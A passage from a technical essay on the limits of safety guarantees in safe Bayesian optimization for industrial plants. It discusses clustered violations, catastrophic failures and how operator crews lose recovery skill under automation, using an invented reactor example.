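The bound is valid only if the earlier patients resemble the present ones, or if the algorithm weights the earlier patients' data correctly. Suppose a trial moves halfway through to a hospital with older patients. When the algorithm detects the change, it pauses, observes the new patients' ages, and gives more weight to earlier patients of similar age. If the mix of patients changes gradually, the algorithm discounts older records and alternates with standard care, as described earlier.

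In simulations, both versions kept violations below the 10% target when the weights were correct. Ignoring a changepoint broke the guarantee, and the effect was worst when the changepoint came early. Each result comes from ten random seeds.

These versions cover only changes in measured characteristics, called covariate shift. They assume that a patient of a given age responds to standard care as before, and that the algorithm detects any shift immediately. On the invented plant, they could allow for a new feedstock if operators measure its composition, but not for fouling that changes the margin while the composition stays the same. The method also counts standard care as safe by definition, which suits a comparison between treatments but not a reactor with a fixed temperature limit.

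The paper's theorem states that each step is safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This claim is stronger than its argument supports, because SAFE-BOCP limits the share of violations over a campaign, not the risk at each step.

### Violations in a cluster

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the mistakes of ordinary conformal prediction are independent from one step to the next when the data do not change. At an error rate of 10%, the chance of a mistake at every one of nine particular steps in a row is one in a billion.

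A change can produce such a run under SAFE-BOCP. In the campaign of 100 trials above, suppose the first 90 are safe. The score falls by 0.09 after each one and reaches about −7.2, and the multiplier is zero from trial 12 onwards. If a coolant pump then loses capacity, the reactor can overheat in each of trials 91 to 99 before the score reaches 1 and the plant returns to a feed rate of 4. The campaign ends with nine violations in 100 trials, which is within its target.

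The Gaussian process may not rule out an unsafe setting any sooner. In the earlier pump example, old readings kept a setting certified through eleven overheated trials, even with a multiplier of 2. The long safe record makes the problem worse because it lets the algorithm take more risk.

Guarantees for shorter periods do not remove the problem. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) bounds the error rate within a time window but notes that the bounds may be uninformative when the window's length is fixed. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) combines several learners, each active for its own interval, to perform well over every stretch of time. This can shorten the period of excess errors after a change, but this method also responds to a change only after making errors.

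In a simulation with an abrupt change, *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that methods without online correction recovered slowly, while the rule of Gibbs and Candès restored coverage mainly by widening its intervals everywhere. In a safe exploration algorithm, such widening shrinks the certified safe set, even in regions that the change did not affect.

Enforcing the long-run rate more tightly can make the risk at individual steps vary more. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, note that even a perfect forecaster's misses fluctuate by chance. With a 10% miss rate over 10,000 steps, the number of misses has a standard deviation of 30. An algorithm that must keep this number much closer to 1,000 has to take more risk after a run with few misses and less after a run with many. They prove that if the permitted deviation in the miss rate over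 $T$ steps shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, the risk at individual steps must move further from the target, even on data that never change. Their theorem limits deviations in both directions, whereas SAFE-BOCP limits only the excess, but its multiplier swings in the same way.

### When the first violation is the last

A bound on the rate of violations assumes that the plant survives each trial to run the next. If the first overheating wrecks the reactor, lowering the target rate does not help, because the proof always allows at least one violation. Even if each overheating had only a one-in-ten chance of destroying the reactor, nine of them would have a 61% chance of destroying it.

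A serious failure can also cut off the feedback the rule needs. Stenger and colleagues describe crash constraints, where operators or automatic safety systems stop a dangerous trial and the algorithm learns only that the trial failed. SAFE-BOCP could still count the failure, but its Gaussian process would have no measurement of the safety margin to use in estimating how far to retreat.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, note that an agent that causes harm may have to go offline and stop learning. Before a new policy acts, they use data from a safe policy to decide how far the new one may depart from it. This avoids learning the limit through violations, but users still accept a stated level of risk, and a change in the plant could make the safe policy's data out of date.

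*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* controls the violation rate but states that this alone is not enough for most high-risk applications, including medicine.

### Where a rate is the right measure

Many violations are neither dangerous nor permanent. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020) separates failures that a system must avoid completely from those that are undesirable but not catastrophic, and treats the second kind as useful information. If a batch of product misses its specification, the plant can reprocess it or sell it at a lower price. Ten such batches cost roughly ten times as much as one, so their share of production is a good measure of the harm. If the plant had to guarantee no violation at any step, it could lose more from reduced exploration than from the bad batches.

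Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021) make this case for cooling equipment in *VABO*. A compressor can tolerate refrigerant that is slightly too hot for a short time, but a large excess can damage the motor's insulation. Their algorithm squares the excess temperature of each violation and limits the sum. A limit of 10 allows ten violations of one degree or one of about three degrees. In a detailed simulation, the algorithm cut power consumption by about 9% in 20 steps compared with the best initial safe setting, and it found good settings much faster than a SafeOpt-type method. An optimizer without the limit reached more than ten times the permitted total. Unlike SAFE-BOCP's guarantee, VABO's depends on the Gaussian process being right.

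Online conformal methods can also account for how severe a violation is. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) replaces the 0-or-1 error with any bounded loss, such as the fraction of a batch that needs reprocessing. The proof requires the most cautious option to have a loss below the target. For a plant, that option is the initial safe set, and a new feedstock can violate this requirement by making even a long-proven setting produce off-specification batches. Operators would then get repeated bad batches at the fallback setting, but the plant would still work and they could use it to look for a better setting.

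## When the plant's recovery depends on a human crew

A plant can tolerate a bad batch, but a stopped coolant pump can wreck a reactor within minutes unless someone intervenes. At many plants, a crew has to notice the fault, find its cause and bring the plant to a safe state. Recovery capacity is what the crew can do in such a case and how fast. The crew is the plant's backup policy, and the crew's recovery capacity can change even when the equipment doesn't.

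### How far a crew can recover the plant

Suppose the coolant pump on the invented plant stops. The reactor heats up faster at higher feed rates, so the crew has $30 - 2x$ minutes before the reactor overheats. Let $C_t$ be the number of minutes the crew would need on day $t$. The recoverable region consists of the feed rates at which the crew has enough time:

$$\{x : 30 - 2x \ge C_t\}$$

A crew that needs 14 minutes can recover the plant from any feed rate up to 8. If the crew later needs 18 minutes, it can recover the plant only from feed rates up to 6. If the plant were still running at 8, the reactor would overheat four minutes before the crew finished.

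The plant's instruments do not detect this loss. At a feed rate of 8, the temperatures, pressures and flows are the same with either crew until the pump stops, and so is the safety margin that SafeOpt estimates from them. The recovery margin, $30 - 2x - C_t$, is a second safety function, and normal operation produces no readings of it.

### Why automation takes away practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating routine work leaves operators with the hardest part of the job, handling abnormal conditions, and removes the practice that would prepare them for it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. After years of only monitoring, the same operator may overcorrect, make the process oscillate, and then struggle to tell whether the fault or the correction caused the oscillation.

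Diagnosis suffers too, because people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it. To diagnose a fault, operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. On the invented plant, a crew at a feed rate of 8 has 14 minutes for the whole recovery. The control system may also have hidden the early signs of the fault by compensating for them until it no longer could.

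Staff turnover can make the loss permanent, because the first operators of an automated plant have often run it by hand but their successors have not. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may need the most investment in training. She draws on earlier experiments and experience of real plants, but doesn't say how quickly a crew slows down.

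### How fast unused skills fade

Psychologists measure skill decay as the difference, in standard deviations, between performance at the end of training and performance after a break. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reproduces figures from Arthur and colleagues, who combined 178 such results in 1998. On average, performance was 0.95 standard deviations worse after the break. After more than a year it was 1.27 worse, but only three results covered breaks that long. The loss also did not grow steadily with the length of the break, since it was larger after one to seven days (1.01) than after one to three months (0.65).

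Tatel's own analysis covers 457 sources on skills with a physical component, such as operating equipment. When people didn't use these skills, their accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and their speed by 0.06. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which analyses nearly the same data, estimates that people lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months without use, and half the speed after about 13 months.

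Tatel's model predicts that speed will be 0.90 standard deviations lower after a skill goes unused for a year. If recovery times on plants like the invented one have a standard deviation of four minutes, a crew that needed 14 minutes would need 17.6 after that year. The upper limit of the recoverable region would fall from a feed rate of 8 to 6.2.

This prediction is an average, and the length of the break explained only 5% of the variation in the speed results. By Tatel's estimate of the remaining spread, 95% of cases would fall between a loss of about 2.1 standard deviations and a slight gain after a year. The crew's time could then be from 13 to 22 minutes. At 22 minutes, the crew could recover the plant only from feed rates up to 4, the rate at which it ran before the optimizer arrived. The long-term estimates also rest on few studies, since only 14 of the 493 breaks lasted more than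 a year.

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated wastewater plant. Operators rarely start up a plant, so they can easily forget how. One group of 80 learned a fixed sequence of 13 steps. Another 80 also had to choose the final steps according to a temperature, and the last 80 had to carry out two sequences at once.

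A week later, a quarter of each set practised the start-up four times with a manual, and another quarter had no refresher. The rest took a single test or did exercises on the procedure without performing it. Two weeks after the training, all the students tried the start-up again without help.

| Start-up procedure | Refresher | Time after training (seconds) | Time two weeks later | Gas produced after training (litres) | Gas produced two weeks later |
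|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | none | 96 | 152 | 337 | 83 |
| Fixed sequence | practice | 100 | 123 | 329 | 207 |
| Choice of final steps | none | 144 | 231 | 396 | 19 |
| Choice of final steps | practice | 137 | 207 | 378 | 106 |
| Two sequences at once | none | 119 | 224 | 490 | 44 |
| Two sequences at once | practice | 129 | 160 | 435 | 294 |

Students without a refresher took 58% to 88% longer than before, whereas the invented crew slowed by 29%, from 14 to 18 minutes. Half an hour of practice prevented much of the loss, but it helped least when students had to choose the final steps.

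The comparison exaggerates the decline, because the figures after training come from each student's best of four attempts and the later ones from a single attempt. But the simulator limited each start-up to 180 or 240 seconds, so the figures don't show how long the slowest students would have taken. The students were also novices with two hours of training, and Frank and Kluge note that job experience reduces skill loss but does not prevent it entirely. The experiment is good evidence that operators can lose their skill at a rarely used procedure within weeks, but it does not measure how quickly a professional crew would lose it.

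### Evidence from pilots and doctors

Some of the skills a crew needs for a recovery may fade more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots handled the controls reasonably well, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and its guidance display switched off. Navigating without the flight computer was harder, and only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

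The researchers also introduced instrument faults and disabled the automatic warnings. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots noticed a problem, but five did not check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became wrong at once, 15 pilots came close to a stall. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session triggered more stall warnings.

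A plant crew could have the same weakness. Suppose the invented crew's 14 minutes include three to detect the fault, six to diagnose it and five to act. If diagnosis slows to ten minutes, the total rises to 18, even though the crew notices alarms and works the valves as fast as ever. A drill that tests only valve handling would miss the change. However, Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so their results show weaknesses but not how much skill the pilots had lost.

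*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after the system was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI.

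The decline was statistically significant, but the study was observational. Zhou warns that the patients before and after may have differed in ways the analysis did not capture, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Detection of advanced adenomas did not fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped.

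These results conflict less than they seem. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study could have missed a sizeable loss. The timing also differed. Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after the doctors had stopped using AI, when lost habits may already have returned, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations. A plant crew is more like the Polish doctors, because it must take over with almost no warning from automation it normally relies on.

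Other evidence is reassuring but limited. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline over three years. The study was done at a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

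These studies looked at pilots and doctors, and none measured how long a plant crew takes to recover from a fault. Together with the experiments on skill decay, they give reason not to assume that a crew's ability to recover stays constant, but they do not show how fast it changes.

### Where a changing crew breaks the proofs

Event-Triggered SafeOpt needs a backup that is safe in every mode of the plant. A recently trained crew and an unpractised one count as two modes. At a feed rate of 8, the crew's intervention works if they were trained recently but comes too late if they are out of practice.

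Other proofs rely on a fixed way back, such as SafeMDP's return route or SafeMPC's stored plan. Suppose a SafeMPC plan requires an operator to lower the feed rate by hand in its third minute. If the operator takes two minutes longer than modeled, the reactor may not reach the safe set on time.

SafeOpt also assumes that every trial produces a new reading of each safety function. On the invented plant, 300 days without a fault produce 300 readings of the temperature margin and none of the crew's recovery time. The crew also gets no practice at recovery during those days. SAFE-BOCP would lower its multiplier because there were no faults, so it would take more risk while the crew was losing skill. A change detector would not detect this loss, because the temperature readings would still match its predictions.

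The argument about two plants with the same history also applies here. No algorithm that uses only plant data can distinguish a plant whose crew rehearses a pump failure every month from an identical plant whose crew last rehearsed one two years ago. The algorithm must either assume something about the crew or use measurements of the crew.

### When the optimizer causes the change

The optimizer itself may shrink the recoverable region. If it takes over the daily adjustments, the crew gets less practice. If it moves the plant to unfamiliar settings, the crew may take longer to recognize a fault. Running the plant harder can also wear the equipment, so that the reactor heats up faster once the pump stops.

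Suppose the crew starts at 14 minutes. Less practice adds four minutes, each unit of feed rate above the familiar 4 adds half a minute, and wear shortens the available time by two minutes. Any one of these changes leaves the crew able to recover the plant from feed rates up to at least 6. With all three, the condition becomes

$$28 - 2x \ge 18 + 0.5\,(x - 4)$$

and the highest recoverable feed rate is 4.8.

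TVSafeOpt could in principle include the recovery margin as another constraint, with a limit $L(t)$ on how fast it may fall. But engineers would probably base that limit on records from before the optimizer was installed. Suppose the crew adjusted the plant by hand every day back then, and the crew's recovery time never rose by more than 0.1 minutes a month. Once the optimizer takes over the adjustments, the recovery time rises by a third of a minute a month. After a year without a drill, the old limit implies that the crew needs at most 15.2 minutes, so the algorithm could still certify feed rates up to 7.4. The crew actually needs 18 minutes, nearly three minutes more than it would have at a feed rate of 7.4.

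A limit that holds for any amount of crew practice, including none, stays valid whatever the optimizer does. But engineers can hardly derive such a limit from records of a crew that practised every day, and it may not hold for recruits who never learned to run the plant by hand.

Machine learning researchers call it performative prediction when acting on a prediction changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Here, engineers use a drill result to predict how long a recovery will take and set the feed rate from that prediction, and the new feed rate changes the crew's practice. Regularly updating the prediction does not always keep the plant safe.

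Suppose operators leave more of the work to the optimizer at higher feed rates, and a year at feed rate $x$ leaves the crew needing $14 + (x - 4)$ minutes. Engineers hold a drill each January and choose the highest feed rate that the result allows:

| Year | Drill result (minutes) | Feed rate chosen | Time available (minutes) | Time needed by December (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 8 | 14 | 18 |
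| 2 | 18 | 6 | 18 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 7 | 16 | 17 |
| 4 | 17 | 6.5 | 17 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 16.5 | 6.75 | 16.5 | 16.75 |

The feed rate settles near 6.67, but in years 1, 3 and 5 the plant leaves its recoverable region, although every drill result was correct in January. If each unit of feed rate slowed the crew by more than two minutes instead of one, the swings in feed rate would grow from year to year.

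Engineers who anticipate the effect can avoid the swings. At a feed rate of 4, the crew has 22 minutes and needs 14, which leaves eight to spare. Each extra unit of feed rate removes two minutes of available time and eventually adds one minute to the recovery, so the feed rate can rise by $8/3 \approx 2.67$ units, straight to 6.67. This calculation requires an upper limit on how strongly the crew responds to the optimizer, and engineers would have to justify that limit like any other limit on change.

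### Using drills as measurements

A drill can supply the reading that normal operation lacks. The crew faces a simulated pump failure, and an observer records how long it takes to bring the simulated plant to safety. Let $c$ be the result in minutes, $E$ the most by which a drill may understate the time a real recovery would take, and $r$ the most that the crew's time can grow per month. After $m$ months without another drill, the algorithm should assume a recovery time of

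$$c + E + r\,m$$

It would then certify a feed rate only if the temperature margin is safe and $30 - 2x$ is at least this number. With a drill result of 14 minutes, $E = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, the limit on the feed rate falls steadily:

| Months since the drill | Assumed recovery time (minutes) | Highest recoverable feed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 6.75 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 |
| 12 | 21 | 4.5 |
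| 14 | 22 | 4 |

After 14 months, the method can no longer certify even the initial safe set, so it would require a new drill or an orderly shutdown even though nothing is wrong.

The method would also have to limit expansion. Before each increase in feed rate, the crew should rehearse faults at the new setting in a simulator, since a result at a feed rate of 4 may not apply at 7. The increase should be small enough to allow for the practice the crew will lose at the new setting, as in the calculation that led to 6.67. The growth rate $r$ also has to hold for the amount of manual work that remains there.

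A drill improves the skill it measures. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns that researchers must separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. Only a crew's first attempt therefore shows how it would have performed in a real emergency, though later attempts are still useful as practice. In experiments by Frank and Kluge, four practice runs with a manual led to fewer mistakes later than a single test did.

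Even a crew's first attempt at a drill may overstate how well the plant would recover from a real fault. The crew may know that the drill is coming, and the shift that takes part may be faster than the one on duty when a pump fails. The algorithm should use the slowest shift's result, or a separate limit for each shift. Bainbridge adds that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so a drill measures recovery only from faults that the trainers have thought of.

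Drills are also too rare to prove a high success rate by themselves. If a crew passes 20 drills in a row, a failure rate of nearly 14% is compatible with the results at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the crew would have to pass 299 in a row, which would take about 25 years at one a month. Recording recovery times instead of passes and failures gives more information, but engineers would then have to assume something about how often unusually slow recoveries occur.

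Researchers have begun to collect such measurements. In *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone used simulator sessions with five military controllers to study how to measure skill decay. *What should I do now?* describes a virtual reality refresher on emergency skills for 24 trainee chemical technicians, tested at three points in time. The paper also notes that the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping. Most plants would therefore have to build their own records before estimating $r$.

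If the bounds on the temperature margin and on the crew's recovery time each hold throughout the campaign with probability at least 95%, both hold with probability at least 90%. When both hold, every trial stays within the temperature limit and the crew can recover the plant if the pump stops. The hard part of this safety argument is justifying $E$ and $r$. The published proofs for SafeOpt, SafeMDP, TVSafeOpt, Event-Triggered SafeOpt and SAFE-BOCP contain no bound of this kind, and none covers a crew that loses skill because of the optimizer's own choices. LILAC+ updates its estimate of an agent's capacity to adapt, but it learns from frequent recoveries in a simulator, and a plant crew may go years without one.

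### Automatic trips and their limits

An engineer may reply that a well-designed plant should not depend on a fast crew. An automatic trip shuts the plant down when a measurement crosses a threshold. On the invented plant, the reactor takes ten minutes to overheat after a pump failure, even at a feed rate of 10. If a trip can stop the feed and open an emergency coolant valve within one minute, the plant can recover from that failure at any feed rate from 0 to 10, regardless of the crew's skill.

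Bainbridge largely agrees. She argues that a plant should shut down automatically where shutdown is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For a reactor with a simple and reliable shutdown, an automatic trip is better than relying on any model of the crew.

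Some processes cannot simply stop. An aircraft in flight has to remain stable, and a reactor may contain enough unreacted material to keep heating up after the feed stops. A trip responds only to the conditions its designers chose to measure, and it needs its own sensor because drift in a sensor shared with the optimizer would affect both.

Trips deteriorate too. Suppose an emergency valve has a 2% chance per year of sticking unnoticed, and the crew tests it once a year. On a random day, the chance that it is stuck is about 1%. If the crew tested it only every five years, the chance would be about 5%. A successful valve test, like a drill result, becomes less reliable with age, but valve tests are easier to repeat and interpret than drills.

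The optimizer can also make the plant need the trip more often by running it closer to its limits. If the valve fails 1% of the time, a plant that needs the trip once every ten years will have one failed shutdown per 1,000 years on average, while a plant that needs it every year will have one per 100 years. The algorithm should therefore count trips as evidence that it has gone too far, even when every shutdown succeeds.

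People still have to maintain the trip, notice when it fails and take over if it does. Following Bainbridge's advice that "automatic systems should fail obviously" makes a failure easier to notice, but a crew that has never had to intervene may still respond slowly. After a successful trip, the crew also has to restart the plant, and Frank and Kluge's students largely forgot their start-up procedure within two weeks.
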